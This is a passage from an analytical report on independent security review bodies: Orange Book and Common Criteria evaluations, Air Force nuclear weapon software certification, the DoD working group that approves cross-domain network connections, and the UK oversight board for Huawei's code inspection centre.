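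The evaluators were partly to blame. By the mid-1980s they were demanding detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little at those classes. A 1988 entry in the centre's online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A former vendor employee told Lipner that evaluators invented an interpretation whenever a product did not work as they expected. In one case, the employee said, they required a computer used only for administration to protect itself from untrusted programs, although it ran none. This is one side's recollection, and ratings would have been worthless if evaluators had let each vendor define the requirements. But vendors had no outside body to take such disputes to.

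It is hard to tell whether the Technical Review Board made this better or worse. Lipner's history does not mention the board. It was supposed to make interpretations consistent, and it may have done so while leaving them unreasonable, since most of its members were evaluators themselves.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's disadvantages outweighed its benefits, though he credits it with making vendors take security more seriously. Most large vendors obtained C2 ratings for their operating systems. Logging and individual access control are now ordinary features, but vendors might have added them anyway. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial products, and products that had passed an evaluation fared no better than the rest. This is strong evidence against the lower classes, where most of the ratings were, but much weaker evidence about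 A1, because so few A1 products existed to attack.

### Commercial laboratories

The NSA evaluated only American products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and vendors who sold abroad needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s governments agreed on an international replacement, the Common Criteria. In the United States, NIST and the NSA ran the new scheme through the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which they founded in 1998. Commercial laboratories, paid by vendors, took over the detailed examination of products, while government staff oversaw the work and issued the certificates.

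The new arrangement added capacity, but the laboratories initially continued to demand extensive design documents and argue over interpretations, as the NSA's evaluators had done. It also did not settle whether the evaluations were worth their price. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, listed evaluation costs and market forces among their concerns and set out six options for the partnership's future, including abolishing it.

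In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features against narrow specifications. Such tests are quicker and leave less room for dispute, but they resemble the auditor's check of the encrypted link against a list.

### Independent analysis of nuclear weapon software

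In a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, an organisation independent of the developer analyses and tests software for a nuclear weapon system. It must show that functions critical to nuclear safety work correctly and that the software does nothing unintended that could compromise safety. Searching for unintended functions is the more valuable part of this analysis, because the developer's own tests mostly cover the functions it meant to build.

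The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), as amended in 2022, makes the manager of a weapons programme responsible for designating the verifying organisation when the Air Force Safety Center requires one. The Safety Center must approve that organisation and agree that it is independent of the developer. The programme manager presumably wants the weapon system certified soon, but an office outside the programme can reject the manager's choice.

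The rules cover software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon, for authorising or monitoring its use, or for making it safe. They also apply to logic built into chips and to some test equipment. Reviewers work from four Defense Department standards, which require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion after an accident, to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, to prevent deliberate unauthorised use, and to keep the weapons physically secure. The analysis therefore has to consider hostile insiders as well as programming errors. However, the manual is a set of safety rules and does not define an attacker by budget and staff as RAND does.

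Some software is exempt from the independent check. The Air Force accepts certification by the NSA or the Department of Energy for software in equipment those agencies provide, if it runs in the same environment as when they approved it. For systems that support essential facilities, the manual also exempts programs that have been on the market for at least five years, if the Air Force uses them as their designers intended. Five years gives users time to discover ordinary faults, but they may still not find a flaw that a foreign state is keeping secret.

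The programme manager uses the results to document that the software meets the requirements, then submits the documents to the Safety Center for approval. Any departure from the design criteria needs permission from the Center's Weapons Safety Division. After approval, the Safety Center issues a safety certification letter, without which an aircraft cannot carry a nuclear weapon. A vendor that disliked the NSA's product evaluations could sell its computers to other customers, but the Air Force is the only buyer of software for dropping American nuclear bombs. It is also the customer for the weapon, so it can pay for the analysis as part of the weapon.

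Even in nuclear certification, it can be unclear what independence requires. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) examined how the Air Force had certified three types of aircraft to carry the B61-12 bomb. The rules required verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the prime contractor. The Inspector General found that the Air Force had complied, but that the office managing the F-35 had trouble interpreting this requirement. The head of the Weapons Safety Division accepted the F-35 verification after corresponding with that office.

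The Inspector General recommended that the manual define each kind of independence, explain how to choose a verification team, and specify how the team may use the contractor's laboratory, equipment and software. A separate team that tests the aircraft in the contractor's laboratory may repeat a mistake built into the laboratory's simulation, but a second laboratory for an aircraft as complex as the F-35 could be very expensive. The Inspector General warned that unclear rules could make future verification invalid or incomplete.

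The Air Force agreed to make the changes by April 2025. The Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists, including some from industry, for a three-day rewrite of the manual (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*). They met in June 2025, and publication was expected later that year (U.S. Air Force, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). A new edition may therefore have changed some of the 2020 rules.

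### Early review by a permanent expert staff

A permanent staff can tell a developer about a weakness while the design is still on paper. The Orange Book's higher classes depended on this, because developers could not reach B2 by adding features to a finished operating system. They had to divide the software into modules and separate its protected core from the start. An evaluator who first saw a flawed design shortly before release could only have refused the rating. The staff also carried knowledge from one product to the next that a panel assembled for a single review would have had to learn again.

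Advising a vendor early, however, makes the adviser a less independent judge of the product. The National Computer Security Center wanted at least some of a product's advisers on the team that decided whether it was ready for evaluation, so people who had spent months helping a vendor with its design then had to assess that design. The review board offered some protection because it could question conclusions the advisers had come to take for granted, but most of its members did the same job on other products.

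Permanence also reduces flexibility. Several of the people who shaped the Orange Book had worked on mandatory controls since the early 1970s, and the centre organised its highest classes around them. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use these controls. A permanent staff can hold a shared belief for a long time when the people who test that belief against the criteria also believe in the criteria. This matters more when a design is unresolved, because no test could prove the staff wrong.

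Staff are also scarce. The NSA had to ration its advice, make products wait for evaluation teams and leave much of the work on new versions to the vendors. A body that reviewed only a few very sensitive sites would have a smaller caseload, though each site might need more attention than an operating system did. It would also need some power over developers. The Safety Center can prevent an aircraft from carrying its weapon, but the NSA's evaluators could only offer vendors a listing that few customers for high-security products were willing to pay for.

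## Approving connections to US defence networks

A US military unit that wants to connect a secret network to a less secret one needs permission from people outside the unit. The unit's authorising official can accept the risk to its own systems, but a standing group with members from across the Defense Department weighs the risk to everyone else on the network. This group decides whether a user may switch a device on, a power the NSA's product evaluators lacked.

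### Why the unit's own official cannot decide alone

The department keeps material of different classifications on separate networks. NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries the most closely held intelligence. Suppose an Army supply unit plans its convoys on SIPRNet but receives delivery schedules from contractors over NIPRNet. Its clerks burn the schedules onto discs and carry them from one computer to the other. The unit wants to replace the discs with a cross-domain solution, in this case a device that filters the files and passes them up to SIPRNet.

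If the filter has a flaw, an attacker who has broken into a contractor's computer could get a malicious file onto SIPRNet and might then reach systems used by the Navy, the Air Force or a headquarters planning an operation. Most of the harm would fall outside the supply unit. The unit's authorising official may not know what other users keep on the network, and without that knowledge she could not weigh their losses properly even if she wanted to.

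The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires two separate authorisations. The unit's official authorises the unit's system, and the department's Information Security Risk Management Committee, or a working group acting for it, authorises the flow of information between the networks. The Director of National Intelligence sets separate rules for devices attached to networks for the most sensitive intelligence.

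### The working group and its parent committee

The Defense Security/Cybersecurity Authorization Working Group (DSAWG) makes most of these decisions. The Department of Defense's *DSAWG Overview* calls it the "community jury" for evaluating risk to the shared networks. An undated Department of Defense FAQ page describes the group's mandate and membership, but some of these details have probably changed, since the page names a cross-domain office that the department replaced in 2019.

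According to that page, the group assesses the risk to the whole community of users from cross-domain connections, "new or unproven technologies and security solutions", commercial lines that carry military traffic, and connected systems that foreign nationals can use. It can also recommend changes to the networks' architecture. Its mandate therefore includes unresolved designs, and it can comment on how the networks fit together before anyone proposes a device.

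Fourteen organisations had one vote each. Eight of them were the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps, the Joint Staff, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the shared networks. The other six were Strategic Command, the cross-domain office, the Director of National Intelligence's chief information officer and three offices of the Pentagon's leadership. Each organisation appointed its own member, normally a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equal rank.

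DISA supplied a non-voting chair and a secretariat. The secretariat sets the agenda, prepares the ballots, follows up on tasks the group assigns and keeps an archive of past decisions. Officers change posts every few years, and the archive lets a new member find out why the group earlier refused a similar device.

The committee above the group consists of the senior officials who answer for risk on the department's networks. It approves the model everyone uses to rate the risk of a connection, settles disputes the working group refers to it, and decides the hardest cases itself. In April 2018 it delegated to the group all requests rated within a set range, and some rated one step outside it. This keeps routine cases away from very senior people. It also gives whoever produces the rating some influence over who decides the request.

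### One request from start to finish

DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* (March 2023) sets out four phases for a request. The supply unit must apply to the boards through the Army's cross-domain support office, which sponsors the request. A colonel or civilian of equal rank who controls the money must confirm the need. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024), the unit may request only a device that the NSA's cross-domain office has approved.

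The support office may find that the unit can do its job without a connection. If the office supports the request, a technical advisory board that meets monthly examines the alternatives, including not using a device at all. In the earlier example of the two offices and their encrypted link, that option was not on the auditor's list.

The department also wants fewer devices. In October 2018 it suspended purchases of new "point-to-point" devices, which a unit buys and runs for itself, and told everyone to use central services as far as possible. DISA and other providers run these services for many customers. If a provider says it can handle the convoy schedules and the unit still wants its own device, a general or a civilian of similar rank must sign a request for an exemption, and the senior committee decides. Units can skip this step for devices used in combat vehicles and similar conditions.

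Suppose no provider can handle the contractors' file format, so the Army chooses an approved device and adds a new filter. A certified laboratory must then check that the filter meets its requirements. For new technology and new versions, the NSA carries out or supervises penetration tests that look for unknown flaws. The unit must deal with every high-risk finding before it tests the device on its own site. Adam, a Pentagon official responsible for systems security policy, says in the presentation *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* that a completely new device would take at least two to five years to build and cost millions of dollars. He advises programmes to buy or modify an existing one if they can.

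Several organisations contribute to the risk rating. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses the partner at the other end of the connection, and DISA assesses the threat from the wider network. The Army's support office usually supplies the rest, so the office sponsoring the request also drafts much of the evidence about the connection's risks. As a check, the technical board's members vote on whether they agree with the rating, and they can change it or recommend further safeguards.

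The request then goes to DSAWG, which can approve a security test at the unit's site. If the technology is familiar and needs no further safeguards, DSAWG may approve operation in the same vote, provided that the Army's support office finds nothing unexpected in the test results. Technology that the department is using for the first time has to return to both boards after the test. This lets the boards review unproven designs again with evidence from a real site, while spending less effort on known ones.

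After the vote, DISA must check the paperwork and issue a written authorisation before the unit can switch the device on. The group or the committee can approve up to three years of operation, but DISA authorises most devices for one year at most and renews the authorisation after an annual review. For that review, the support office checks that nobody has changed the device's security settings and looks for new vulnerabilities, and the unit's authorising official confirms that the unit still needs the connection. Under the 2015 policy, inspectors also visit during the first year of operation and at least every three years after that.

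Because this conditional authorisation lapses by default, nobody has to prove that the device is dangerous in order to end its use.

The published time limits and averages come from documents of different ages.

| Step | Published figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Papers for a DSAWG decision | Two weeks before the meeting | Before 2019 |
| Briefing to DSAWG | 15 minutes to present, 15 to discuss | Before 2019 |
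| Obtaining a one-year authorisation | About six months on average | Before 2019 |
| Papers for the technical board | 14 days before the monthly meeting | 2023 |
| Security test at the site | Two weeks within a 90-day window | 2023 |
| Interim authorisation in an emergency | 24 to 48 hours when necessary | 2015 |

DSAWG's meetings normally ran from 8.30 to 17.00, which leaves room for at most 17 half-hour briefings without breaks. Half an hour is too short to examine the design of a filter, so the detailed examination has to take place in the laboratory, at the technical board and within the members' own organisations during the two weeks before the meeting. The briefing must include the exact wording of the proposed decision, with its limits of time and scope, so that members know what they are voting on.

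### What happens while a unit waits

Six months is a long time to rely on discs for planning convoys. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes software developers who also relied on discs, burning CDs by hand before DISA could use an Amazon device to move their files between networks. Discs are also unsafe. Adam says one reason to use cross-domain devices is to reduce malware infections and leaks from removable media.

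The 2015 policy lets an authorising official in the unit's own service approve removable media for this purpose, so the clerks' discs need no vote from the Navy or the NSA. Yet an infected file on a disc can harm the Navy or the NSA as much as one that came through a device. A working group that looks only at the proposed device may compare it with having no connection, although the unit will go on burning discs if the device is refused. A refusal could therefore leave the network worse off. Deciding faster would not solve this problem, but the group could ask every applicant how the data moves now and how much of it there is.

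In an emergency, DSAWG's chair can grant an interim authorisation after consulting the members whose organisations it affects. If the connection looks high-risk, the chair must also consult a more senior official. The whole group considers the request afterwards. By then, troops may depend on the connection, and members will probably find it harder to refuse than they would have before it was authorised.

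Software updates cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The unit has to submit most planned changes as new requests, because a series of small changes could turn an approved device into one that nobody has reviewed. But a board that meets monthly is too slow to approve a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. DISA's guide allows the technical board to exempt minor patches, and members can vote electronically on matters that nobody is likely to dispute.

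### The NSA's cross-domain office

DSAWG decides on individual connections, but the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office at the NSA sets the requirements for the devices. The office began work in 2017, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies formally established it in February 2019 to replace an earlier joint office. It keeps a list of approved devices and a "sunset list" of devices that users must retire.

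Its requirements, called Raise the Bar, cover how manufacturers design and develop a device, how laboratories assess it and how users deploy it. Adam says the office updates them every year to account for new threats, new technology and discovered vulnerabilities. They apply to all cross-domain devices that the US government operates.

In January 2022 the White House strengthened the office's position by issuing National Security Memorandum 8. As Adam summarises it, the memorandum clarified the NSA director's authority as national manager for national security systems, which are broadly the government systems that hold classified information or support military and intelligence work. It made the cross-domain office the main adviser on cross-domain devices to the owners of these systems. It also made the office responsible for developing standards for the devices and running the government's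 testing programme, so that all agencies' devices go through the same tests.

The people who write the requirements therefore work separately from those who decide whether the convoy schedules justify a connection. This is sensible because the NSA's specialists know more about attacks than a Marine Corps colonel does, but are no better at judging how much a supply unit needs its files. The separation isn't complete, since the NSA also votes in the working group.

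### Raising requirements for devices already in use

Suppose that two years after the supply unit gets its device, the NSA's office learns of a weakness in how such filters work. It puts a different design into the next edition of Raise the Bar and moves the old device to the sunset list. The unit now has to find a replacement by a set date, although it has broken no rule and its device still meets the requirements under which DSAWG approved it. The office also puts devices on the sunset list when a manufacturer stops supporting them or a newer version replaces them.

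If the unit needs longer, it must apply for an exception, normally at least a year before the date. The application must explain why no approved device will do and include test results and a plan for the replacement. The senior committee decides or delegates the decision. If a device has a serious security problem, the committee can agree that users must remove or replace it immediately. It can also order a unit to move to a central service. The unit then has 30 days to produce a plan and 12 to 18 months to carry it out.

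When a device's entry on the list changes, every owner of that device has to explain themselves at the next annual review. If an owner ignores the change, the committee can order disconnection through the military chain of command. The NSA's product evaluators had no comparable power over devices already in use.

The department is more lenient in practice than these powers suggest. Under the 2018 delegation, DSAWG can handle the annual review of a device that falls short if the manufacturer and the user are "actively working to resolve the issues". This is reasonable when the device supports an operation and no replacement exists. But a manufacturer can work actively on a problem for years, and each yearly extension looks small. The 2015 policy required quarterly reports on devices that had passed their retirement date, so senior officials should at least know how many there are. A firmer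 rule would limit the number of extensions or require a more senior official to approve each successive one.

Central services make it easier to raise requirements, because a provider can upgrade one installation for many customers. But if the convoy schedules, a hospital's records and an air base's maintenance data all pass through the same filter, one flaw exposes all three. To reduce a related risk, the 2015 policy suggests using different devices where information crosses more than one classification boundary. An SL5 site would use encryptors from two suppliers for much the same reason.

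### How independent the working group is

The members of DSAWG are independent of the supply unit, which neither appoints them nor controls their pay. Most of them work for organisations that share SIPRNet with it. The Navy's representative, for example, has a selfish reason to object to a weak Army device, because it could harm the Navy. A lone authorising official would have to imagine the harm to other organisations, so giving some of those organisations a vote may be the best feature of the arrangement.

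The voters are much less independent of the department. Of the fourteen, only the representative of the Director of National Intelligence came from wholly outside it, and the cross-domain office was a joint one. Every member's organisation also needs approval for its own connections, so the Navy's representative may hesitate to block an Army request if he expects to need the Army's vote later. The Army's representative helps Army staff get onto the agenda and prepare their briefings, and also has a vote. This structure gives members the opportunity to trade favours, though none of this shows that they do.

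DISA's combination of roles is especially awkward. It runs the networks, supplies the chairs of both the working group and the technical board, votes, contributes to the risk rating and issues the authorisation. It also provides central services that compete with the unit's own device. DISA's staff may honestly believe that the central service is safer, and they may be right, but a unit that disagrees has to argue its case in meetings that DISA chairs. A new review body could avoid this by taking its chair and secretariat from an organisation that offers no product of its own.

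The arrangement is stronger on technical judgement. DSAWG doesn't have to accept a manufacturer's account of its device, because certified laboratories and the NSA have tested it. The laboratories charge fees, so they have some reason to please the organisations that send them work, but the NSA inspects them and can recommend that they lose their certification.

Intelligence agencies' devices get much less scrutiny. To connect one to a Defense Department network, the agency registers it and supplies its own official's authorisation, along with evidence from a site test. DSAWG's chair then approves it for a set period, without the usual votes on risk. A flaw in one of these devices would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service trying to get into SIPRNet as a flaw in an Army device.

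The vote also includes no organisation whose job is to question the department as a whole. If all fourteen organisations underestimate the same foreign service, or want quicker connections badly enough to accept a poor risk model, the vote will not reveal it. An inspector general or a congressional auditor could test for this from outside. They could, for example, ask specialists who had no part in a sample of approved requests to rate the risk again, then compare the new ratings with the originals.

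The formal rules have been stable recently. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, lists no new edition of the cross-domain policy or of the department's main risk-management instruction between January 2024 and August 2026. It might not record changes to DSAWG's charter or how its members work. It does record that in May 2025 the department renamed the headquarters that receives reports of unauthorised connections, now called the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command.

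Rules and process guides cannot show whether the system keeps attackers out. Useful evidence would include how many requests DSAWG refuses, how many devices are running past their retirement date, and how often intruders have come through devices the group approved. DISA could probably produce the first two numbers without much work, because it already records the department's cross-domain devices and requests in a central database on SIPRNet, but the third would include only intrusions that were detected.

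## Inspecting a private supplier: Huawei in the United Kingdom

The US Defense Department owns its networks and can disconnect a device that doesn't meet its requirements. The British government had less control over Huawei, a Chinese company that sold equipment to private telecoms operators such as BT and Vodafone. The operators chose what to buy, and Huawei owned the code inside the equipment. But from 2010, specialists with British security clearances inspected that code in Banbury, Oxfordshire, at a centre that Huawei owned and paid for. In 2014 the government added a board to oversee the centre.

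### The 2010 agreement

British officials had been managing the risks of Huawei's equipment since about 2004. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei supplied it with equipment and source code. The arrangement gave the government an inside view of Huawei's products and plans, and presumably improved Huawei's chance of staying in the British market.

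The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes two kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, staff tested a piece of equipment by itself, mostly with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they imitated part of an operator's network and looked for ways to attack the product there. HCSEC set priorities with the operators and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which approved the yearly programme. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over this role and wanted HCSEC to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

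Huawei agreed a budget with the centre each year. The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020. They worked for Huawei, but GCHQ sponsored their security clearances, at the level required for members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they had this clearance, which typically took six months. The requirement slowed hiring. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers, and eight people joined.

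Huawei and GCHQ chose the centre's managing director together. For the appointment that took effect in March 2015, Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and the two sides picked three candidates. A GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, which included Huawei's global security officer. Huawei then ratified the choice of David Pollington, who came from Microsoft. A letter from Huawei gave the managing director authority over the centre's money, hiring and purchases.

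### The Oversight Board and its audit

The centre depended on Huawei for salaries, code and equipment, so outsiders had little reason to trust its conclusions without further checks. The National Security Adviser reviewed the arrangement and recommended an oversight board, which the government set up in early 2014 to ensure that the centre was independent, competent and effective.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* lists the board's eleven members. The head of the NCSC was chair, and an executive director from Huawei's headquarters was his deputy. The others were the managing director and the communications director of Huawei UK, the centre's managing director, the NCSC's technical director, three officials from government departments, and one security executive each from BT and Vodafone. Four of the eleven, including the centre's managing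 director, worked for Huawei or its British subsidiary.

The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed, so Huawei's members could not block a critical report. In practice, the board agreed its reports of 2016 and of 2018 to 2021 unanimously. But every member had to confirm any change to the board's terms of reference in writing, which seems to have given Huawei a veto over any extension of the board's powers.

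Each year the board commissioned an audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for it, and security-cleared staff from the accounting firm Ernst & Young carried it out. They checked who controlled the centre's budget, hiring, purchases and programme, who saw the centre's findings first, and whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time.

The auditors never reported a major concern, but they found lapses. In 2019 Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The letter that gave the managing director his authority expired that December, and Huawei issued a new one only later.

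The board had told the auditors not to judge whether the overall model was appropriate or whether the technical work was good. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, reviewed the staff's technical competence separately. The audit could therefore show that Huawei's headquarters was not pressuring the centre, but not that such a centre could make the networks safe.

The board sent its annual report to the National Security Adviser, who passed it to the National Security Council and informed Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The report was also public, and the board repeatedly stated that it had withheld nothing for a confidential annex. The other review bodies described so far published much less about the weaknesses they found.

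### Was the inspected code the code in use?

A tool called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine-readable program that equipment runs. The centre's inspectors read source code in Banbury, while Huawei built the binaries in China and delivered them to the operators.

Suppose the inspectors study the source code of a telephone exchange's login program and find no flaw. If Huawei built the exchange's software from a different copy of the code, the inspectors have cleared a program that the exchange does not run. The mismatch might be sabotage, but it could equally be the mistake of an engineer who took an old file from the wrong folder.

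A reproducible build removes this doubt. It produces the same binary every time anyone runs it on the same source code with the same tools, so inspectors can build the program themselves and compare the result with what the operator has installed. The centre aimed for a slightly weaker test called binary equivalence, which allows differences that do not matter.

The centre first attempted this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters was sending it only part of the source code. In 2016 the board still thought the work showed promise. That December, Huawei promised complete code, and by the end of 2017 it had redelivered every package. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the centre seems to have been inspecting incomplete programs for its first six years or so.

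Even with complete code, the builds did not match. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traces the problem to Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some compilers could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

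The lack of a reproducible build weakened the favourable findings most. If inspectors find a flaw by testing the delivered binary, the flaw is real wherever the binary came from. But if they find nothing wrong in the source code, or confirm there that Huawei has repaired a fault, they learn little about the network, because the software running on it may have been built from different code. The government most needed the favourable findings, since the arrangement was meant to give it assurance. Binary equivalence would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code, not that the code was good.

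### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The table gives the centre's completed evaluations and the board's conclusion in five of its first seven reports.

| Report | Year examined | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 | 10 | 4 | The centre had provided assurance that risks were sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | 3 | Limited assurance |
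| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | 3 | Limited assurance, with no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | 5 | Individual faults repaired, but no overall improvement in quality |

In July 2018 the board told the National Security Adviser that it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, mainly because the link between source code and binaries was unproven. The board had described this limit a year earlier. By July 2018 Huawei could reliably rebuild one of the four products in a trial, and the board expected it to be able to rebuild all of them by mid-2020.

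Many of Huawei's circuit boards also ran an operating system that it had bought from another company. That company would stop supporting the operating system in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep selling or supporting some of the products for longer. All programs on the operating system shared a single memory, so an attacker who broke into one program could take over the rest.

In March 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. The centre had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station to see whether Huawei's improvement programme was working. The older version held 70 complete copies of the encryption software OpenSSL, in four different versions. The newer one held only six, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

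Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory. In a part of the base station that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of these functions, and about 22% to another family, used unsafe versions. In some places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone reading the code. The board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

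The board never published an exact total of vulnerabilities. The centre reported "several hundred" vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few very poorly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. Because a higher count can result from either worse products or better inspection, the comparison of two versions of one product is stronger evidence.

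The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains that Huawei may receive full details later if a flaw is of national significance, so that Britain can protect itself first, and that this happened with one flaw in 2019. ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* adds that the flaw was fixed before anyone could exploit it. That year the centre also found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. In repairing them, Huawei introduced another major fault, a command that switched off some of the product's defences.

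The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* was more favourable about repairs. During 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported to it. The phrase "limited assurance" no longer appeared in the board's summary or conclusions. The NCSC expected to give better assurance in future, but mainly because of a telecoms security bill then before Parliament. It still saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality.

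### Deadlines without penalties

The board and the NCSC set or agreed several deadlines, with mixed results.

| Work | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to repair the 4G base station's software | 19 October 2018, extended by a week and then by four more | The NCSC found no substantive progress |
| Binary equivalence for all products | Mid-2020, later all official releases from December 2020 | Eight product builds met the test in 2019, and the 2021 report again gives eight |
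| New security design for the fixed-line equipment | June 2020 | Huawei had rewritten some of the code and repaired the known flaws by the end of 2020 |
| Replacing the old operating system | Support ended in 2020 | 17% of affected boards updated or replaced by the end of 2019, and another 35% in 2020 |

The oversight board reported that only 25% of the circuit boards affected by the old operating system remained to be dealt with in 2021. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52%, but the other 23% had dropped off the list without being repaired because they had reached the end of their supported life. The oversight board still called this progress remarkable during a pandemic, since technicians often had to visit the equipment in person.

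When Huawei missed a deadline, the board could ask again, publish its disappointment and continue to give only limited assurance. It could not order a repair or remove equipment. The NCSC could direct Huawei to make particular repairs in an extreme case, and did so once in 2019, but it did not consider this a sustainable way to manage the risk. The NCSC also required Huawei to rewrite all the faulty code in the fixed-line equipment, but Huawei had rewritten only part of it by the end of that year.

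The board had no say over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei system for handling text messages although the centre had found problems in evaluating it. The operator was expected to move to a version that the centre could evaluate, but had not done so by the time the 2018 report came out. An American unit in the same position would not have received permission to connect. In Britain the operator carried the risk, with advice from the NCSC, the regulator and the responsible ministry.

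The arrangement also still depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020 a contractual dispute or uncertainty limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre would analyse. The board did not describe the problem in detail, but it insisted that no contract should limit that choice. It also reported that Huawei had confirmed the centre would keep operating on the existing model for 2021.

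### Why the government removed Huawei from 5G

On 28 January 2020 the government announced how operators should handle higher-risk suppliers. Huawei could remain if operators followed the NCSC's plan for managing the company's risks. The plan included the centre's continued work. Ministers decided this after the board had twice publicly reported that it could give only limited assurance and had described the engineering defects in detail.

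The United States had meanwhile tightened its sanctions, adding Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019 and Huawei UK later. The list restricts a foreign organisation's access to American goods and technology. Because the centre belonged to Huawei UK, the sanctions delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

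In May 2020 the United States extended its restrictions to more products that foreign companies make with American technology. Huawei had already begun to replace American components in its designs, so the centre would have to examine unfamiliar hardware. The NCSC feared that under the new rules neither it nor the centre could give sufficient assurance for some products. On 14 July the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC also advised them to stop buying certain Huawei products.

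The board had no input into the decisions of 2020. The government already knew about the defects when it let Huawei stay in January, which suggests that the new American rules, more than the board's findings, caused the change by July. The findings may still have mattered indirectly, because the NCSC might have been more willing to trust Huawei's redesigned products if the company had had a reliable engineering process. Ministers may also have considered relations with Washington and opinion in Parliament, which the board's reports do not cover.

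In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The American law firm Skadden also distinguished the findings from an accusation of spying in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), but thought the UK's 2019 report strengthened American officials' concerns. Poor engineering was still a security problem, because attackers can exploit accidental flaws as well as deliberate ones.

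### Huawei's replies and the problem of borrowed credibility

In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in Huawei's build process, but the company did not accept the findings. Later work showed that the faults existed across its product lines. In 2018 Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. A year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan, and the board noted that Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without any discernible improvement.

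Huawei responded to specific demands. It delivered the missing source code three months early, greatly reduced the duplicate components in the 4G base station and simplified the build process for some products used in Britain. The NCSC objected that Huawei repaired the faults inspectors pointed out without changing the process that had produced them. In 2021 Huawei told the board that it looked forward to the government's new technical standards, which would apply to other suppliers as well.

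A critic of the arrangement can argue that an inspection centre lends a supplier credibility that the inspections do not justify. Operators and foreign governments may give more weight to British intelligence's supervision of the centre than to the centre's findings. The best evidence for this criticism is the 2016 report, in which the board advised that the centre had provided assurance about the risks. Nobody had yet shown that the centre was inspecting the code in use, although the board had openly described binary equivalence as unfinished work.

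The later reports are evidence against it, because few governments have criticized a company's engineering so harshly in public. But a harsh report can still reassure some readers. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* said that, according to the 2020 report, all perceived risks were manageable, while ITPro's headline was about flaws of national significance.

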